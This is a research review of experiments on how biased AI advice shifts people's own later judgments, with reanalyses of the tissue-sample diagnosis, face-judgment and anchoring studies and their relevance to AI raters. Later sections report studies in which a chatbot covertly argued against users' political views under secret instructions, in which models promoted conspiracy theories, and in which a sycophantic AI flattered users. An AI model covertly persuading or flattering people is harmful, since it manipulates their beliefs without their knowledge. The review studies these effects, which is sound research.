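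When asked afterwards, 58% of the AI group in Experiment 2 and 81% of all participants in Experiment 3 said they had noticed errors in the AI's advice.

### The same task with medical students

Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, gave the task from Experiment 2 to 86 first-year and third-year medical students. They thought future doctors might take a diagnostic task more seriously and check the AI more carefully. With the labels visible, the AI group got 35% of the 40/60 samples wrong, the same as the online participants, while the control group got 1% wrong. In the unaided phase, the AI group got 26% wrong and the control group 1%. The AI group called 76% of the 50/50 samples positive, compared with 39% for the control group.

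About three quarters of the error persisted among the medical students after the AI was removed, compared with less than half in Experiment 2. The procedures were nearly identical, so the difference is hard to explain. The disease was invented and the rule took a minute to learn, so medical knowledge could neither help nor hinder.

The published significance tests overstate how certain these results are. As Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues point out, the tests treat every answer as independent, although each student gave many. A student who gets one 40/60 sample wrong is likely to get the next one wrong too, so five answers from one person carry less information than one answer from each of five people. The usual correction is

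effective number of answers = total answers ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

where m is the number of answers per person and ρ is the correlation between two answers from the same person. Each group gave 43 × 5 = 215 unaided answers on 40/60 samples. If every student simply repeated their first answer, ρ would be 1 and the effective number would be 43. Even then, chance alone would produce a gap as large as 26% to 1% less than once in a hundred experiments, so the main finding survives. The earlier experiments don't have this problem, because Vicente and Matute analysed one score per person.

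A second finding is less certain. On the other unaided samples with a right answer, the AI group made almost no errors and the control group made about 2% (p = 0.012). Vicente and colleagues interpret this as a small gain in skill from an AI that was right about those samples. But each student judged 15 of these samples, and a correlation of only 0.05 between one student's answers would raise the p-value above 0.05. Even if the difference is real, it may not be a gain in skill.

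### A shifted threshold

One change in a person's judgment could produce all of these results. At the start, a participant calls a sample positive if more than 50% of its cells look dark. The AI labels 40/60 samples positive and 30/70 samples negative, so its labels fit a rule with the threshold somewhere between 30% and 40%. Suppose the participant picks up that rule and now says "positive" above 35%:

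| Sample | Correct answer | AI's label | Threshold at 50% | Threshold at 35% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30/70 | Negative | Negative | Negative | Negative |
| 40/60 | Negative | Positive | Negative | Positive |
| 50/50 | None | Never shown | Either | Positive |
| 60/40 | Positive | Positive | Positive | Positive |

The participant now gets the 40/60 samples wrong, calls the 50/50 samples positive and still gets the 30/70 samples right. The new threshold also explains the spread to ambiguous samples, which lie well above it. In signal detection terms, the participant's criterion has shifted with no change in sensitivity.

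Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, who suggest this interpretation, note that it could also explain the medical students' better results on other samples. The improvement may therefore be a side effect of the bias rather than a gain in skill. Nobody judges the mixtures perfectly, so a person with a threshold of 50% will occasionally mistake a 60/40 sample for a negative one, while a person with a threshold of 35% almost never will. This fits the results of Experiment 3, where people working alone got 1% of the 60/40 samples wrong if they had already used the AI and 4% wrong if they hadn't.

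The published averages allow a rough estimate of how far the thresholds moved. If people's impressions of a sample vary around its true mixture in a bell curve, then

threshold = 50 − 10 × z(P50) ÷ [z(P50) − z(P40)]

where P40 and P50 are the proportions of 40/60 and 50/50 samples that people call positive, and z is the same function as in the formulas for d' and c. For the medical students who had used the AI, z(0.76) is 0.71 and z(0.26) is −0.64, which puts the threshold at about 45%.

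| Unaided judgments | 40/60 called positive | 50/50 called positive | Estimated threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2, no AI before | 5% | 43% | 51% |
| Experiment 2, after AI | 18% | 58% | 48% |
| Experiment 3, no AI before | 7% | 53% | 50% |
| Experiment 3, after AI | 33% | 74% | 44% |
| Medical students, no AI before | 1% | 39% | 51% |
| Medical students, after AI | 26% | 76% | 45% |

The average threshold moved 3 to 7 points, much less than the 15 in the example, partly because many people hardly changed. In the AI group of Experiment 2, the standard deviation of individual error rates on the 40/60 samples was 31 points. It would have been about 17 if everyone had the same 18% chance of getting each sample wrong, so a minority must have made a large share of the errors.

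The estimates don't use the 30/70 samples, so these can serve as a check. The calculation predicts that people who had used the AI would get 2% of them wrong in Experiment 2 and 6% in Experiment 3, and the actual error rates were 2% and 5%. The predictions are less accurate for the 60/40 samples. The predicted error rates are 9% and 4%, but the actual rates were only 2% and 1%, so the bell curve is at best an approximation.

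Thresholds can apparently move in the other direction too. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) made the AI wrong on the 60/40 samples instead. Participants who had received no warning later got 24% of those samples wrong on their own, compared with 6% for people who never had the AI.

An independent word-set experiment by Benk and Miller offers some support. People who saw the AI's recommendations were more willing to say "yes" in the last ten trials than in the first ten, while people who worked alone did not change. Those who knew more about the task were better at telling the two kinds of case apart, but their criterion for saying "yes" was no less prone to shift. If inherited bias is a shift in this criterion, expertise may protect evaluators less than one would hope. However, Benk and Miller tested members of the public, and only while the AI was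 available.

### Remembered labels

People might also have learned which label goes with which kind of picture, without changing their threshold. They could have noticed that samples that look slightly too light usually come with the label "positive", and then supplied that label themselves once the AI was off. They can't have memorised individual samples, because no two were identical.

This explanation makes the same predictions as a shifted threshold for every kind of sample in the experiments. It predicts errors on the 40/60 samples and none on the 30/70 samples, which the AI had labelled correctly. It also predicts that people will call 50/50 samples positive, because these resemble the 40/60 and 60/40 samples, and the AI had labelled both kinds positive.

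An experiment could separate the two explanations only if the AI made a mistake that no single threshold can reproduce, such as calling 30/70 samples positive and 40/60 samples negative. People could learn this pattern by copying labels but not by moving a threshold.

What raters learn from a reference checker that misses invented sources would affect which mistakes they make after it is removed. A rater who has learned to pass answers that cite invented sources will make mistakes only on similar answers. If the rater has instead become more willing to approve answers in general, the mistakes will appear in many kinds of borderline cases, including ones the checker would have judged correctly.

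### Doubts about the rule

Some participants may have concluded that the simple rule they had learned was incomplete, which would have been fairly sensible. They had learned it in a few minutes of practice, and then the AI, which the medical students' instructions presented as a new aid for doctors, contradicted it ten times. No one told them which was right. If they did conclude this, their later errors reflect a new belief about what counts as a positive sample, and one sentence from the experimenter might have corrected it.

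The questionnaires give some support to the idea that people who copied the AI believed it. In Experiment 2 and among the medical students, people who made more errors on the 40/60 samples also rated the AI as more accurate, with correlations of about 0.6. In Experiment 3, however, the correlation was close to zero. Participants also gave their ratings after the task, and anyone who has agreed with an adviser throughout is likely to think well of it.

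The researchers asked participants about their own performance and the AI's, but not about the rule. It would be better to ask people how dark a 40/60 sample looks and what makes a sample positive. Someone who answers "about 40%, and that's enough" has changed the rule, while someone who answers "a bit more than half" has kept the rule but sees the sample differently.

Rating guidelines are much vaguer than a rule about majorities. Raters who must decide whether an answer is "helpful" might infer what the guidelines mean from a consistent assistant. If the assistant's interpretation is wrong, they will keep making the mistake when they work alone, believing that they are following instructions. This is an inference, since no one in these experiments had to interpret a vague standard.

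### Slow return to careful looking

Vicente and Matute also consider the less worrying explanation that people who have relied on labels need time to start paying attention again. If so, the errors should fade during the unaided phase. Vicente and Matute argue against this because the errors in Experiment 3 stayed at a similar level throughout that phase, and because inattention alone wouldn't push people towards "positive" on the 50/50 samples.

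The 60/40 samples give another reason to doubt that inattention caused these errors. They are exactly as close to an even mixture as the 40/60 samples, so a careless person should get both kinds wrong about equally often. But in the unaided phase of Experiment 2, the AI group got 18% of the 40/60 samples wrong and only 2% of the 60/40 samples.

### Minutes, an invented disease and no feedback

The unaided phase came right after the phase with the AI, and in two of the 2026 experiments the whole session averaged only 13 or 14 minutes, so the experiments show an effect that lasts for minutes. The 2023 paper concludes that biased advice can influence people "in the long term", which goes beyond what it tested. Vicente and colleagues are more careful, and recommend testing people again after a washout period, a break long enough for temporary influences to wear off. A rater who loses access to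 an assistant halfway through a shift is in much the same position as these participants, but one who returns to work after a weekend away may not be.

The invented disease could make the effect look larger or smaller than it would be in real work. Participants had no experience they could use to check the AI's advice. A radiologist who has seen thousands of scans, or a rater with some independent sense of whether an answer is true, might be less affected. But the task was so easy that people working alone made almost no errors, and those who worked with the AI still copied its mistakes. Vicente and colleagues suspect that the effect would be stronger on complex tasks, where an AI's mistakes are harder to spot. No one has tested this with the same design.

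The AI's mistake was also unusually regular, affecting every sample of one recognisable kind and no others. Real assistants tend to get some cases of a kind wrong and others right. An irregular error should be harder for people to turn into a rule, but it is also harder to notice.

Participants never found out whether their answers in the main task were right. This is unrealistic for doctors, because they often learn later what was wrong with a patient. It is closer to the situation of raters, who often have no answer key.

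Feedback would probably help people see that the AI is wrong about one kind of case, but it may also affect their answers on other cases. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Federico Cabitza and Lucía Vicente in which medical students received AI advice. Some cases followed a diagnostic rule that nobody had told the students about. One group also learned after each case whether they and the AI had been right. When the students later worked alone, this group got 56% of the hidden-rule cases right, compared with 48% for students who had received only advice. But the correct answer to every hidden-rule case was "positive", and the feedback group did slightly worse on the other cases (74% against 78%). They may have discovered the rule or just become more likely to answer "positive".

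### Evidence from other laboratories

No outside laboratory seems to have repeated the tissue-sample experiment. Vicente and Matute worked on every version, joined by two colleagues from Milan for the 2025 study. They preregistered their plans for Experiments 2 and 3 and published their data, which makes it less likely that they chose a favourable analysis after seeing the results. But only a new team with new materials can show whether the effect depends on these images and instructions.

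*Confident Teacher, Confident Student?* (2024) comes closest to a negative result. People classified images alone, then with an AI's help, then alone again, and all six groups were about as accurate in the last stage as in the first. This doesn't contradict Vicente and Matute, because overall accuracy can stay high even when people keep making an error they copied from the AI. In the unaided phase of their Experiment 2, the AI group was right on about 94% of all samples that had a correct answer, compared with 98% for the comparison group, although the AI group made more than three times as many errors on the 40/60 samples.

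*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) found instead that people's accuracy after using a chatbot fell from week to week. In each session of the four-week study, participants judged whether pieces of information were true, first alone, then with the chatbot, then alone on new items. The chatbot generally corrected people's misconceptions, so they probably weren't repeating its errors when they later judged alone. A loss of skill or effort seems more likely.

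There is one report from real medical work, a case study by Kwong and others that Vicente and Matute describe in their 2026 paper. Clinicians who repeatedly saw an AI model's predictions about a kidney condition in children gradually changed their own decisions. Kwong and colleagues believe the clinicians had intuitively worked out which criteria the model used. The study had no comparison group, so it can't rule out other causes, such as growing experience with the condition. Stronger independent support comes from the psychologists Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot, who found that people absorb an AI's bias in tasks quite different from this one.

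## How repeated exposure shifts a person's own first answers

In the tissue-sample experiments, the AI's label appeared with the sample, so people could copy it. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments, with 1,401 participants in all, in which people gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. Their first answers gradually took on the AI's bias, but improved when the AI was accurate.

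### How a small human bias became a large network bias

Fifty people each saw 100 arrays of 12 faces, for half a second per array, and said whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. The faces were blends of a sad and a happy expression in varying proportions, so every array had a correct answer, and half of the arrays were more sad. People answered "more sad" 53% of the time, a bias of 3 percentage points. Most of the bias came from the first quarter of the session, when they answered "more sad" 57% of the time, and it nearly disappeared in the rest (52%).

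Glickman and Sharot then trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 answers and tested it on 300 new arrays, again half of them more sad. The network answered "more sad" 65% of the time, so a bias of 3 points had become one of 15. To find out why, they trained the network on other sets of labels as well:

| Training labels | Correct labels | Bias in labels | Network's accuracy | Network's bias |
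|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | 100% | 0 points | 96% | 1 point |
| True answers, with 3% switched | 97% | 3 points | 94% | 3 points |
| Participants' answers | 63% | 3 points | 66% | 15 points |
| Random answers, 53% "more sad" | 50% | 3 points | 50% | 50 points |

The network must give one answer per array, and it is trained to match the labels as often as possible. When the labels were random, the faces did not help predict them, so the network learned the best available strategy, which was to answer "more sad" every time and be right 53% of the time. When the labels are nearly all correct, the network can usually predict them from the faces, and the slight excess of "more sad" labels makes little difference. The participants' labels had the same small bias but were wrong 37% of the time, so the bias was more useful for predicting them than it is for predicting nearly correct labels.

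Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, calculated how strong this effect is for the best possible classifier. Suppose the two kinds of case form overlapping bell curves that are D standard deviations apart, a distance like d', and a share p of the labels are "more sad". The classifier that makes the fewest errors then says "more sad" in this share of cases:

share = p × Φ(D/2 + L/D) + (1 − p) × Φ(L/D − D/2), where L = ln[p ÷ (1 − p)]

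Φ is the inverse of z and turns a distance back into a proportion. If p is 0.53, the share is 53.5% when D is 2, about 55% when D is 1, and 69% when D is 0.25.

The network trained on participants' answers matched 69% of its training labels, as a classifier with a D of 1 would. At that D, it should have chosen "more sad" about 55% of the time, but it did so 65% of the time. The 55% estimate assumes that the faces follow bell curves, which they may not, but noisy labels are probably not the whole explanation. Leino and colleagues also found that the usual training method gives weak clues too much weight when there are too few examples, which can tilt a classifier's answers even if the labels are balanced. That may have happened here.

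The exaggeration also depends on requiring the model to pick a single answer. In *Addressing Discretization-Induced Bias in Demographic Prediction*, Dong, Schein and colleagues (2024) studied a commercial voter file that lists each person under their most likely racial group. In North Carolina, the file's share of Black voters was 28.2% lower than the share who described themselves as Black, and picking the most likely group accounted for 11.9 points of that gap. Drawing each label at random, in proportion to the model's probabilities, would have removed this part of the error, but it would also have mislabeled more individuals. In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto similarly found that how much a model amplifies bias depends on whether its outputs behave like samples from its training data. An assistant that always gives raters a verdict might therefore expose them to a stronger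 bias than one that reports a probability.

### How people's first answers moved

Fifty new participants judged 150 arrays alone and answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. They then judged 300 more in six blocks. For each array they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could change their own. The instructions described the network as an AI trained to perform the task.

Participants' first answers were "more sad" 56.3% of the time on average, and the rate rose from 50.7% in the first block to 61.4% in the last. They gave these answers before seeing the AI's answer for that array, so they weren't copying it. They must have learned something from the earlier arrays and applied it to new ones.

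Glickman and Sharot leave open how long the bias lasts. People gave each first answer only moments after seeing the AI's answer to the previous array, and the researchers didn't bring anyone back later to work without the AI.

### Human partners and swapped labels

People might pick up a bias from any partner, so Glickman and Sharot repeated the procedure with humans in place of the network. One group saw 100 arrays with the original participants' answers, then judged ten new arrays alone. Unlike the network, this group did not significantly amplify the bias, answering "more sad" 55% of the time. Fifty new participants then saw this group's answers as they worked, and their own first answers barely changed.

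The AI's greater influence in that comparison could have come from its answers being more biased than the human ones, from people treating a machine's answers differently, or from both. Glickman and Sharot therefore ran two more groups of 50, with the AI's answers labeled as a person's in one group and people's answers labeled as an AI's in the other.

| Source of the answers | Label | Average shift in first answers | Answers changed after a disagreement |
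|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 6.4 points | 33% |
| AI | Person | 3.9 points | 17% |
| People | AI | 2.5 points | 32% |
| People | Person | 0.9 points | 11% |

The label had a large effect on how often people changed their answers. They did so in about a third of disagreements with a supposed AI, whether or not a real AI had produced the answer. The shift in their first answers depended more on the answers they were shown than on the label. The label made that shift grow faster over the six blocks (p = 0.026) but did not significantly change its overall average.

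People who saw human answers labelled as an AI's deferred to them almost as often as people who saw the real AI's answers, but their own judgment shifted less than half as much. If the same is true of raters, how often they accept an assistant's suggestions could be a poor measure of how much their own judgment has changed.

In a companion article, *AI-induced hyper-learning in humans* (2024), Glickman and Sharot suggest three reasons why people may learn faster from AI than from each other. An AI's answers are more consistent, it can draw on more data to argue persuasively, and people often believe it knows more. The face network gave no arguments, so only consistency and perceived knowledge could have mattered. Its answers were more consistent and more biased than the human ones, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of consistency and bias.

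### Accurate, biased and noisy algorithms

A second task tested whether people also learn from an accurate AI. The 120 participants watched 100 dots move for one second, then estimated the percentage going from left to right. They judged 30 displays alone and 30 with each of three algorithms, in varying order. The accurate algorithm always gave the correct percentage. The biased one overestimated it by 25 points on average, and the noisy one made errors of about the same size in both directions.

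People gave their own estimate, then decided how much weight the algorithm should have in a joint answer. They saw the algorithm's estimate only after that, so they had to rely on what they had learned from earlier displays.

With the accurate algorithm, people's average error fell from 15.0 points to 13.5. In a follow-up, 50 people who worked only with this algorithm for five blocks reduced their error by 3.6 points, improving from block to block. Practice might explain some of that improvement, since no comparison group did the same five blocks alone. But practice can't easily explain why people in the main experiment made smaller errors with the accurate algorithm than with the noisy one, where the average error was 14.4 points.

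The biased algorithm pushed people's estimates in the direction of its bias. They overestimated by 2.7 points with it and by 0.6 points alone. In another follow-up, 50 people who worked only with the biased algorithm shifted by 5.0 points, a fifth of the algorithm's own bias, and the shift grew by about a point per block. The noisy algorithm caused no such shift, although its errors were just as large. An assistant whose errors all lean one way may therefore harm a rater's own judgment more than one that is merely unreliable.

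The same learning process probably explains both the improvement and the bias. Someone who estimates 45% and then sees the AI answer 60% has received a correction, which is useful if the right answer is 60% and harmful if it is 40%. People had no independent answer key, so they couldn't check which kind of correction they were getting. Glickman and Sharot point out that it is rational for people to learn from an AI they believe is better at the task than they are, even if they end up more biased.

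The bias would not have shown up in average error. Average error with the biased algorithm was 14.7 points, slightly lower than the 15.0 points people had averaged alone, perhaps because practice offset the harm. Similarly, raters who learn from the reference checker might get better at spotting misquotations and worse at spotting invented sources, while their overall score rises.

AI advice can also counteract people's existing biases. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments in which 782 people chose character traits that fitted strangers' faces. Recommendations that matched gender stereotypes made people's choices more stereotyped, while those that went against the stereotypes had a weaker influence but still eliminated the bias and even reversed it. The researchers measured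 these effects while the advice was on the screen, so people may not have carried the improvement into later judgments.

In the four-week misinformation study, participants' unaided accuracy fell, which suggests that accurate help doesn't always teach people anything. The dot task may be easier to learn from because every display requires the same skill and comes with a simple numerical correction, while each news story requires different facts.

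### Pictures of financial managers

Glickman and Sharot's last main experiment used Stable Diffusion, an AI system that generates images from written descriptions. They asked it for photographs of financial managers, and 85% of the results showed white men. Only 44.3% of financial managers in the United States are men of any race.

Participants looked at six faces at a time, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups, and chose the person most likely to be a financial manager. Fifty participants then saw 100 sets of three AI-generated portraits, for 1.5 seconds per set, while another 50 saw abstract patterns. Both groups then repeated the task. White men's share of the choices rose from 32.4% to 38.2% in the portrait group and fell from 28.4% to 27.3% in the other group. The two changes differ by 7 percentage points.

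In this study, people made their final judgments after the AI's output was gone, and a comparison group did the same task without having seen it. The result therefore meets the definition of a lasting effect, though only for the minutes after exposure. It is less clear whether the shift was an error in judgment, because the question has no definite right answer and some participants may have taken 300 pictures of financial managers as a hint about what the experimenters expected.

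### What people noticed

After the dot task, participants rated how much each algorithm had influenced them, on a scale from 1 to 7. They rated the accurate algorithm's influence about a point higher than the biased one's. Their ratings of the biased and noisy algorithms did not differ significantly, although only the biased one had pushed their estimates in one direction.

Glickman and Sharot also argue that the biased and accurate algorithms influenced people equally, so people underestimated the biased one's influence. The evidence for equal influence is weak. One of their two measures divides each person's shift by that person's bias when working alone. That bias was close to zero on average, and dividing by numbers near zero gives unstable results. The other measure compares the three algorithms within each person, which shows their relative influence but not the absolute size of their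 effects. It is safer to conclude that people didn't recognise the biased algorithm's particular effect on them.

People can't deliberately correct a shift in their judgment unless they know it exists, which way it goes and roughly how large it is. When people worked alone on the faces, they lost most of their initial bias within a few blocks, but when they worked with the AI, their bias kept growing. Perhaps the AI changed their sense of a normal answer, since someone who answers "more sad" 60% of the time looks restrained next to an AI that does so 65% of the time. A rater who has taken on an assistant's bias might likewise see their growing agreement with it as a sign of skill.

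People also misjudge how much AI influences their everyday decisions. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people real product descriptions with customer reviews and AI summaries, some of which the researchers had altered to be negative. Participants consistently rated the reviews as more helpful than the summaries, even though the summaries sometimes influenced their opinions more.

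Awareness of an AI's influence or mistakes may not be enough to protect people's judgment. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a study of AI arguments tailored to each participant, people recognised that the AI was using their personal context to influence them, but their rankings still changed. Most participants in the tissue-sample experiments noticed that the AI made mistakes, yet many still repeated them. Raters can know that an assistant is sometimes wrong without knowing which of their own answers to change.

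### When the loop grows and when it dies out

Glickman and Sharot trained a network on people's answers and showed that it biased new people. They did not train a second network on those people's answers, so the "snowball effect" they describe is a prediction. A simple recursion shows what it depends on. Let h be people's bias in round n and m the model's bias, both in percentage points:

m(n) = a × h(n), up to a maximum of 50

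h(n + 1) = w × m(n)

Here a is how much the model multiplies the bias in its training labels, and w is the share of the model's bias that people take on. Below the maximum, each round multiplies human bias by a × w, so the bias grows if a × w is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1.

The face experiment suggests illustrative values for a and w. The network turned a 3-point bias into a 15-point bias, so a is 5. People's first answers shifted by 6.4 points on average, so w is about 0.42. After only one block, the shift was 0.8 points, so w is about 0.05. For nearly correct labels, the network left a 3-point bias unchanged, so a is 1.

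| Human bias | Noisy labels, long exposure (a = 5, w = 0.42) | Noisy labels, short exposure (a = 5, w = 0.05) | Accurate labels, long exposure (a = 1, w = 0.42) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Round 1 | 6.3 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Round 2 | 13.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Round 3 | 21.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

In the first case, human bias stops growing at 21 points because the model already outputs "more sad" every time. In the other two, the bias shrinks toward zero. These figures only illustrate the recursion. In practice, a and w would change as the labels and people's trust changed.

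The recursion also leaves out any bias that people already have. If each new group adds e points of its own, and a × w is below 1, human bias settles at e ÷ (1 − a × w). With accurate labels and long exposure, a bias of 3 points would settle at about 5.2, so even a loop in which bias stops growing can leave people more biased than they would otherwise be. Models may add biases too. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) argues that language models usually exaggerate the biases in their training data and have some of their own, such as a preference for text written by language models.

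Repeated training doesn't always amplify bias. In some image-classification tests in *Data Feedback Loops*, bias fell over the training rounds when the model supplied only half of the new labels. The paper suggests that the growing dataset made the model's probabilities more accurate.

People can also make each generation of a model better. Sühr, Samadi and Farronato (2024), in *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration*, gave 1,408 people puzzles in which they had to pack the most valuable items within a weight limit. People often improved on a model's suggestions, though they sometimes submitted something worse. The researchers estimated from these results that repeatedly training new models on people's assisted answers would bring performance to about 92% of the best possible value. But people could easily add up the value of a packing and compare it with the model's suggestion,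 while raters who judge whether a long answer is helpful have no such check.

A loop can even produce false beliefs when nobody's initial observations are biased. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, modelled one AI that learns from N − 1 people, who in turn learn from it. People treat the AI's view as independent evidence, although it partly consists of their own earlier views, so they count the same evidence twice. If λ₁ is the AI's trust in each person and λ₂ is each person's trust in the AI, the group becomes confident in a false answer when

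(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

With 100 people, trust levels just above 0.1 are enough to produce the effect, where 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. Qiu and colleagues note that trust may fall as groups grow, and that fact-checking and independent sources of knowledge counteract the effect. Their evidence from real use is mixed. The variety of ideas in people's messages to ChatGPT dropped after the release of some new models, but in other cases it increased over time.

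In principle, people can avoid double counting by giving repeated evidence less weight. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) tested this in a simulation where people kept passing an AI's reports back to it without adding anything new. Models trained to discount these repeats drifted at least 65% less on average. The people were simulated, so the result doesn't show whether human evaluators could learn to do the same.

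## How long changed beliefs and opinions last

The diagnosis and perception experiments tested people within minutes of their last contact with the AI, so they can't show whether a rater would still be biased the next day. Researchers have waited longer in experiments on other kinds of judgment, including factual beliefs, prices and political opinions. In several of these, the change shrank over time but was still there weeks or months later.

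### Corrected misconceptions after two months

Corbett and Tangen (2025), in *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths*, tested the same people up to two months after a single conversation with an AI. Their 375 participants rated 16 misconceptions about psychology, such as the claim that we use only 10% of our brains, from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers then targeted the one that each person believed most strongly. One group had a three-round conversation with a chatbot that argued against it. A second group read a textbook-style passage on the subject, and a third chatted with the AI about something unrelated, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. The average ratings of the targeted misconception, among people who completed all four surveys, were:

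| | Before | Just after | 10 days later | 2 months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI correction | 91 | 52 | 50 | 57 |
| Textbook passage | 93 | 62 | 64 | 66 |
| Unrelated AI chat | 89 | 85 | 78 | 75 |

The difference between the AI and textbook groups was no longer statistically significant after two months, so Corbett and Tangen concluded that the textbook group had largely caught up. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed the data and found no clear sign of catching up. They estimated the AI group's lead at 9.8 points at first, 12.9 after ten days and 8.2 after two months. The lead at two months was similar to the initial one, but it no longer counted as significant because some participants had dropped out and the original statistical test was stricter.

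The AI group's lead over the unrelated-chat group shrank, but about 62% of that change came from improvement in the unrelated-chat group. Part of that improvement may come from the way the researchers chose the misconceptions. The highest of a person's 16 ratings is probably a little higher than usual for that person, so the next rating will tend to be lower even if the belief hasn't changed. Similarly, if researchers picked the raters who had copied an assistant's error most often and retested only them a month later, some of the raters would seem to improve even if their judgment hadn't changed.

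Dropout adds some uncertainty, because a fifth of the unrelated-chat group had left by two months, compared with 12% of the AI group. If those who left still held their misconceptions more firmly than the analysis assumes, the comparison group's share of the change would be smaller than 62%, though still over half in the versions of the analysis that kept every estimated rating between 0 and 100.

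The conversation changed the belief it addressed, but ratings of the other 15 misconceptions did not differ significantly between the groups. In the tissue-sample experiments, by contrast, people also made the AI's error on ambiguous samples that it had never labelled. This may be because a misconception is a single claim, while a threshold for calling a sample positive applies to every sample a person sees.

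*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) reported that conversations with GPT-4 Turbo reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and that the effect remained two months later. These participants had moved towards the truth, and an error might not last as long as a correction. In the later experiments of *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), models argued either for or against a conspiracy theory that the participant was unsure about. The models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it. A subsequent correction reversed the increase, but raters can receive such a correction only if somebody has noticed the assistant's error.

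### Anchors after one week and after eight

If an anchor works by making people think of reasons why it might be right, its effect could last after they've seen it. In *The durability of anchoring effects*, Mussweiler (2001) found that an anchor still influenced people's estimates a week later, according to a summary by Mussweiler, Englich and Strack in *Anchoring effect*. They argue that the effect can't come simply from the number staying in memory, because the phone numbers, bills and other figures people see in a week would have displaced it.

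An anchor's effect may weaken over time. *The Effect of Depth of Processing and Delay on the Anchoring Effect* describes a 2008 experiment by Blankenship and others in which anchors had less influence after a week than immediately. Yoon and Fong (2019), in *Uninformative Anchors Have Persistent Effects on Valuation Judgments*, add that the effect in this research did not last if people were mentally occupied with something else when they considered the anchor. This fits the idea that people remember the reasons they thought of, not the number. If so, a rater who thinks carefully about why an assistant's score might be right could be more biased a week later than one who barely glances at it, but no one has tested this with raters.

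Yoon and Fong extended the delay to eight weeks. In their first main study, 150 students drew a random number from 0 to 99 and said whether they would buy each of six products, such as a computer mouse or a restaurant dinner, at that price in dollars. They then named the most they would pay for each. Each student had a 5% chance of having to act on one of these answers with real money, which gave them a reason to answer honestly. For every extra dollar in the random price, students offered 24 cents more. The effect fell by about 10 cents in the first week and then levelled off. Students who came back after eight weeks still offered 14 cents more per dollar.

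Only 41 of the 146 students could recall the random price at the end, and they were not noticeably more affected than the others, so the students weren't simply repeating a remembered number. In a second study, with 628 people online, some considered the random price but did not name their own price until a week later. The random price affected them about as much as it affected people who had named a price straight away and did so again a week later, so people weren't just trying to be consistent with their first offer.

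In a third study, which used random prices as anchors, the effects of high anchors faded faster than those of low and medium ones. People who had seen high prices made inflated offers at first, but a week later their offers were on average no different from those of people who had never seen an anchor. An assistant that scores answers too harshly might therefore influence a rater for longer than one that scores them too generously, although findings about prices may not apply well to quality scores.

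In all of these experiments, researchers asked people about the same question or product again. A rater seldom sees the same chatbot answer twice, so a lasting anchor would matter mainly if it influenced how the rater judged new answers, and the experiments on anchors don't show that it does.

### Questions with no agreed answer

Many of the questions raters face are matters of preference, like how much someone would pay for a dinner. Raters may have to decide which of two answers is more tactful, or whether a reply about immigration is fair. If an assistant has changed a rater's view of what is fair, checking the ratings against an answer key can't reveal it.

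Writing with an opinionated assistant can change a person's views. In a 2023 experiment by Maurice Jakesch and others, 1,506 people wrote a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used an AI that the researchers had set to suggest sentence continuations favouring one side. These people argued for that side more often in their posts, and their answers to a survey afterwards leaned the same way. Two later experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci and others, with 2,582 people in all, found similar shifts on other social and political questions. Warning people about the bias did not prevent these shifts. The surveys came soon after the writing, so they do not show how long the changes lasted.

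Some evidence suggests that conversations have longer effects. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, an AI tried to strengthen or weaken people's views on issues such as housing and immigration. The conversations made people less confident in their views for up to 21 days, but did not measurably strengthen anyone's views. A rater who has lost confidence might still prefer the same answer but choose the middle of the scale more often, and a record of which answer won would not show this change.

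Flattery may work differently, because a flattering AI agrees with what people already think. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues report five studies with 3,075 participants. In one, a representative sample of Americans used a flattering AI for three weeks. By the end, they were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family, and they were less satisfied with their real-life social interactions. These results are about where people seek advice rather than what they believe, and because participants were using the AI throughout the three weeks, they don't show whether the effects last after use stops. The nearest equivalent for raters would be becoming more willing to consult the assistant, which can happen without any change in their unaided judgment.

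### Eight weeks of covert argument

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) found that weeks of exposure to an opinionated AI had a smaller effect than a single conversation. They built a chatbot with the usual features, such as web search and voice input, and 3,160 registered voters in three US states used it for four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other participants kept the ordinary chatbot, and in the final survey some of them had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

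Eight weeks of covert argument changed support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, while a single open conversation changed it by 21 points. The 1-point change could easily be due to chance, but a more sensitive three-question measure showed a small effect of 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation.

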